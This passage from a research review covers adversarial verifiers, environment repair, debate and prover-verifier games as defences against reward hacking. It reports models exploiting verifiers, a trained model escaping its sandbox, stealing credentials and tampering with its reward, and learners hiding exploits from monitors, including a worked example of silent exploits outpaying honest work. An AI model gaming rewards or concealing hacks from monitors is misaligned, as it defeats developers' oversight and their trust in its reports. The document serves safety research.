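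| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Separated only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Separated, one repair with gates | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Separated, one repair without gates | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |
| Separated, repeated repair with gates | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
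| Separated, repeated repair without gates | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

Separation accounted for most of the reduction in successful published exploits, as expected for exploits of that kind, but it barely lowered the success rate of an attacker that could read the verifier's code. Repeated repair brought that rate down to 63.1%, and it was still falling when the rounds ended. Even so, Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the hardened tasks. The corresponding rates per attempt were 74.2% on SETA and 81.1% on KernelBench, where GPT-5.6-Terra had run the repair loop. Opus 5's success rate on KernelBench without the code had fallen to zero, so a verifier that seems secure can still be exploitable by an attacker that can read its code.

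An agent in training normally cannot read its verifier, so the fall from 69.9% to 12.1% better reflects ordinary conditions. But the agent makes many attempts at similar tasks, so an exploit that works once in eight tries still matters.

Repeated repair has an advantage over fixing everything at once because some weaknesses appear only after others are fixed. On one KernelBench task, the hacker returned correct answers during the verifier's correctness check and worthless ones during its speed test. The fixer then made the verifier check the timed answers too. The hacker responded by computing one correct answer and reusing it, so the next repair changed the input on every run. The one-off method in the table collected up to 15 successful attacks against the separated verifier and then made a single repair. The comparison somewhat favours the loop because it spent more on model usage, about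 $1.45 per task against $0.24 for the one-off method.

When validation was skipped (bottom row), attackers did slightly worse, but honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. A learner trained with that verifier would often receive no reward for correct work.

The hacker's main advantage was its access to the verifier's code, not its ability. When Zeng and colleagues stopped the hacker inside the loop from reading the verifier, Opus 5's success rate when attacking with access to the code rose from 63.1% to 91.2%. A weak model that can read the source code can evidently find many, though far from all, of the flaws that a stronger one would find.

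### Review of training environments at Anthropic

Developers have begun to routinely attack or audit their own verifiers. While building a programming benchmark, Zeng, Liu and Lin (*Multi-step SWE*, 2026) attacked each verifier and added a check for every attack that worked. They then tested each check against both the attack and the reference solutions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes a "hack agent" that probes coding environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. The model's developers used the findings to tighten the environments and reran the agent until it could no longer find an exploit in any of them.

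Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the problem at a large laboratory more fully. Anthropic had built an automated review that checked all its environments (training tasks with their tools and verifiers) before and during training, but by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, but some were flagged for broken tasks or misconfiguration rather than reward hacking, so the share that was hackable is smaller.

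Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The 2016 proposal relies on human labels to settle whether the checker's findings are correct, but at this scale the labels were sometimes wrong.

The review resembles that proposal but does not implement it. It looks for many kinds of defects, and people repair what it flags. Anthropic does not describe rewarding an agent for finding exploits, or making such an agent part of a reward function. The hack agent in *MiMo-V2.6* is closer to the proposal because its job is to attack, but it too works on the environments from outside.

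To learn what would happen without this effort, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, report that the model learned to cheat. In simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack. Where a test had no clear grader, however, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of sabotaging research.

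This is the strongest reason to repair verifiers before training rather than just discount bad scores afterwards. However, the experiment deliberately used a high concentration of hackable environments, and another language model simulated the systems under attack. It shows that a lot of rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, but not how much is enough. Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had also contributed to real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. It later investigated and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying of these incidents, and saw no increase in such reasoning during training.

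### Repair while the learner trains

Zeng and colleagues suggest that their loop could keep running as a learner improves, but they leave testing this inside reinforcement learning to future work. A month later, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent tested part of the idea in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026). They trained a small model on 256 programming tasks with exploitable verifiers. Little seemed wrong for the first 50 training steps, but by the last ten of 160 steps, 66% of the model's attempts were exploits.

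In their method, rules flag passing attempts whose code behaves suspiciously when it runs, such as by altering the tests. A larger model then writes a repair, which takes effect only if it leaves the task's requirements unchanged, makes the exploit fail and still accepts honest solutions. The attempt that triggered the repair keeps its reward, so the learner gains nothing at that step by disguising what it did. The researchers also tried withholding reward whenever a monitoring model flagged the learner's output. The learner began to describe its exploits as routine engineering, and the monitor soon caught fewer than 1% of them.

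Repairing verifiers during training cut exploits from 36.9% of attempts to 0.06%. On separate tasks with unrepaired verifiers, the share that the model could solve honestly within eight tries rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Repairing tasks one at a time before training fixed only 9 of the 256 and left the exploit rate at 37.2%, since most exploits had yet to appear. But copying those early repairs to similar tasks protected 192 tasks and held exploits to 0.05%. Much of the benefit therefore came from spreading repairs. Making them during training had a smaller advantage, with the model solving 46.7% of the separate tasks compared with 41.7% when the copied repairs were made beforehand, and the margins of error were wide.

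Repairing verifiers after the model had already learned to cheat worked poorly. It ended exploits on the training tasks within two steps, but the model still cheated in 86% of its attempts on the tasks with unrepaired verifiers. Fixing an exploit removes the reward for it, but the model can keep cheating wherever a similar exploit still works.

The study used a model with 4 billion parameters and short Python tasks. It had no separate attacker, so a repair could begin only after the learner had found an exploit and earned reward from it. The checker proposed in 2016 would find exploits before the learner does, but running such an attacker throughout reinforcement learning remains untested.

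## Debate, and deciding what counts as an exploit

The 2016 proposal works only if the checker is in some sense more powerful than the learner and a human can recognise that what the checker finds deserves a low score. Amodei and colleagues did not settle whether either condition would hold.

### What "more powerful" can mean

Developers often can't give the checker the advantage of a larger network, because the learner is already the strongest model they have. But a checker can have other advantages, such as greater access. A learner normally receives only its score, whereas a checker can read the verifier's code, which is how weaker models hardened tests against stronger ones. A checker can also read the learner's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o caught reward hacking by the stronger o3-mini this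 way. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

A checker can also spend an hour on an answer that took the learner a minute. The extra time helps more with a single case than with the search as a whole, because the learner makes a great many attempts during training. A memory of past exploits also helps, because once a repair works, the old trick no longer earns reward and the learner needs a new one. How much this helps depends on whether repairs carry over to new tricks, and in the experiments by Tamber and colleagues they often did not.

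Finding a flaw can be easier than avoiding one, because a programmer has to get every line of a long program right, while a critic has to find only one wrong line. But when the checker has to protect a whole reward function, the learner has the advantage, because a single exploit that the checker missed is enough if the learner can reach it. If a function had 20 exploits and the checker found each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, it would find all 20 only 12% of the time.

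### Debate as a way to label hard cases

A person can lift the rug, see the hidden coffee spill and label it as an exploit. A subtle error in a long proof is harder to label, because the person may read the faulty step and not notice the mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help people judge such cases.

In a debate, two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), and each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning. One of the paper's examples asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited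 passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to know either point about passports beforehand.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should favour honesty. Neither agent has to lie, and both may give the same answer. A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, so the debate can follow a single disputed line of argument instead of covering them all.

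Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much this could add. They replace the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. The judge's reach then depends on who else takes part:

| Set-up | Formula | Questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | $H(q)$ | P: those the judge can answer directly |
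| One agent gives an answer $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP: those with an answer the judge can check |
| An opponent replies with $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | Those where some answer survives every reply |
| Agents alternate for polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE: those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

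The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". PSPACE contains NP and is widely thought to be far larger.

Counting prime numbers shows how an opponent can help a weak judge. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 170. She must say how many lie in each half, and answers 95 up to 500 and 75 above 500. The true figures are 95 and 73, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then has to divide her 75 between 501–750 and 751–1,000, and Bob again picks a half where her count is wrong. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If the limit were 100 digits long, checking every number would be hopeless, but the halving would take about 330 rounds.

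The result assumes agents that play perfectly and a judge that applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and list ways people may fall short of that ideal judge. A person may reject a sound argument because its conclusion conflicts with their existing beliefs, or may be unable to follow the argument.

### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues also tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could not lie about a pixel, but each could choose pixels that helped its case. The judge had been trained on randomly chosen pixels and did not change during the debates.

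The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, and sided with the honest player on 88.9% of images when the players chose the six pixels in a debate. With four pixels, the corresponding figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These comparisons are not exact, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but between only two in the debates. The liar could, however, pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. In another version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit, the judge considered all ten, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Debate still helped, but much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one digit.

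The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest player would need to show the blank space where an 8 has a stroke. A debater who knows the truth can still lose if it can't show the judge the decisive evidence. Similarly, no label could help a reward function whose camera shows only a photograph taped over the lens.

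### Debate and the 2016 checker

In debate, a debater attacks one answer in front of a judge, whereas the checker in the 2016 proposal searches through whole situations, including ones the learner has not yet tried. Debate could therefore help label a suspicious case once it is found, but it would not search for the covered spill. The basic debate game also does not correct the judge after a mistake.

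Agents can also exploit the judge. Irving and colleagues expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training a model to predict the human verdict in most of them. The debaters would then be optimising against a learned reward again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge.

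*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a better outcome. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the judgements that people supply in RLHF. Compared with ordinary RLAIF, debate reduced reward hacking and kept the judge accurate as training continued. The model that wrote the answers also reached a higher peak accuracy and avoided the later decline seen in ordinary training. This is the debate result most relevant to adversarial reward functions, because it tests whether a reward resists exploitation by the model being trained on it. However, adding an opponent does not reliably protect the judge, since debaters in a similar set-up learned to win with spurious criticisms.

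Results also differ between human and AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate led people to correct their judgements, but not weaker AI models. Replacing people with a weaker model may therefore remove the ability that makes debate useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. In that comparison, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

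### Training a verifier on deliberate deception

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets up a contest closer to the search in the 2016 proposal. A language model called the prover writes solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, should accept. The solutions should be correct when the prover is in its helpful role and wrong when it is in its sneaky role. Every problem has a known answer, so a program can label each solution correct or wrong without a human.

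The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score relative to the average for that problem and role. A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average earns the sneaky prover 0.8 but would give the helpful prover −0.8. Any solution at or below the average receives −1 in either role. The prover therefore has to be more convincing than average before it gains anything from being right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky one.

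Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, a new verifier learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover then trains against it. Because each verifier starts afresh, it can learn about earlier tricks only from its training data, which mixes solutions from all the previous provers.

With a verifier trained using about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a small flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. The researchers also trained separate attackers, which could fool the verifier until the fourth round. A verifier ten times larger resisted all of them after the initial round, within 8,000 training steps.

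Increasing the verifier's size did not always help. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds, and one a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, making a checker different from the learner may help as much as making it stronger.

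Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, although that test was a pilot with design flaws. The same process that hardens a verifier can thus produce an attacker that is better at fooling humans. The verifier improved because it had a correct answer for every problem, which the 2016 proposal lacks.

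### The shortage of true labels

When the correct answers aren't known, an adversarial checker is at a disadvantage that more computing power does not remove. The policy can learn about the reward function by trying things and receiving scores. Even scores that humans would call wrong are useful to it, because it is trained to maximise them. The checker also needs human judgements to decide what counts as an exploit, and these are far scarcer than scores.

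Suppose a policy makes 100,000 attempts in a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes to judge one. In eight hours the reviewer labels 96 attempts, or about one in a thousand. The reward function can score the other 99,904 immediately, and the policy learns a little more from each score about what gets rewarded.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots. A human verdict can apply to any task and comes closest to what the designer intended, but it is expensive. Cheaper verifiers can judge far more behaviour, but a high score from them is weaker evidence that the robot did its task. They are also less reliable on behaviour unlike what they were trained on, and a policy hunting for exploits tends to move towards such behaviour.

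A generative adversarial network avoids this problem because its discriminator trains on a collection of images known to be real. There is no comparable collection of honest work for every task, and people would sometimes disagree about what counts as honest. For example, a coding agent asked to speed up a program might optimise it only for the input sizes in the test. Whether that is an exploit or sensible engineering depends on whether the user needs other sizes, which the task description may not specify. Training a checker and a policy on each other's outputs cannot determine what the user needs.

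The checker can also become too adversarial. If it earns reward whenever an attempt fails, it can increase its reward by testing requirements that the task never stated. An honest learner might then fill its code with pointless safeguards, or find that no solution passes. Zhong and colleagues' solver and the gates Zeng and colleagues used guard against this by testing whether honest work still succeeds. But both teams worked on tasks with reference solutions or a clear way to complete them, and such tests are harder to build for essays or advice.

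### Replies to the argument

The shortage of labels would matter less if a checker learned more from each label than the policy learned from each score. This is plausible where checking is easier than producing. A person who could not write a proof may still be able to follow one, and a model that has learned why one faked result is unacceptable may recognise many others. Kirchner and colleagues' small verifiers show that a checker can be effective against a much larger model, but those verifiers had as many correct labels as they needed for training. The weak transfer between exploits in Beigi and colleagues' experiments is a reason not to assume that a few labels will be enough.

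A stronger reply is that many exploits in current systems are clear-cut. If an agent is asked to configure a display and instead replaces a system program with a script that prints the expected output, anyone can see that it didn't do the task, without a theory of human values. The information needed to catch the exploit exists, but it doesn't reach the reward function before training reinforces the trick. Better checkers could remove many exploits of this kind, even if subtler ones remain. Someone still has to look and act on what they see, and reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct flags.

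Two procedures could restrain an overzealous checker and make better use of scarce labels. The first is a right of appeal. A learner that faces an impossible task or a faulty test could submit specific evidence, such as a missing file, to a separate and more thorough reviewer instead of cheating.

To discourage frivolous appeals, the learner could also state the probability $p$ that its appeal will succeed and receive a penalty of $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. For an appeal with a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.57. Honest estimates therefore minimize the average penalty, provided that the learner cannot mislead the reviewer.

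The other procedure is a random audit, which examines a small share of all attempts, including unflagged ones. If reviewers audit 1% of attempts, they will almost certainly sample an exploit that appears in 1,000 of them, but they have only a 1% chance of sampling one that appears once. Amodei and colleagues suggested something related elsewhere in their 2016 paper, under the heading of scalable oversight. Their learner would see its true reward, from careful human evaluation, in only a small fraction of cases and would have to learn which more readily available signals predict it. A cleaning robot that hid a mess under a rug would break the link between the user's satisfaction and the true reward, so the learner should avoid doing this.

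Audits and appeals still need a trustworthy final judge, but they reserve that judge for the cases where a label is most useful. Debate might help when a person finds one of these cases hard to decide. If the judge cannot recognise an exploit even after a careful look, a random audit will miss it even when the sample includes it.

### Teaching a learner to hide

A checker can also make exploits harder to find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), examines a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

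The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence about hacking. The learner in Lu and colleagues' experiment also disguised its exploits when a monitor could reduce its reward.

Training can favour concealment. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 40% of the time, and an exploit always passes unless a monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90% of exploits that the model describes openly and 20% of those it does not mention. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the average reward is 0.4 for honest work, 0.1 for an open exploit and 0.8 for a silent one. The monitor therefore discourages open exploits, but the model still gets twice as much reward from silent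 exploits as from honest work.

The danger applies to any checker that penalises only what it detects, whether it monitors reasoning, code or a robot's camera feed. Penalties may still help when optimisation is light, as *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor to the reward could then produce more capable and better-behaved agents. But according to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task already depends partly on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability.

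If a model's written reasoning isn't penalised, it remains useful as evidence. A checker can use it to find and repair flaws without punishing the attempts that revealed them, much as Lu and colleagues let such attempts keep their reward. Training could also teach a learner to hide what it thinks will earn high reward, which is a reason to prefer a checker that queries the reward function directly over one that relies on the learner's claims.
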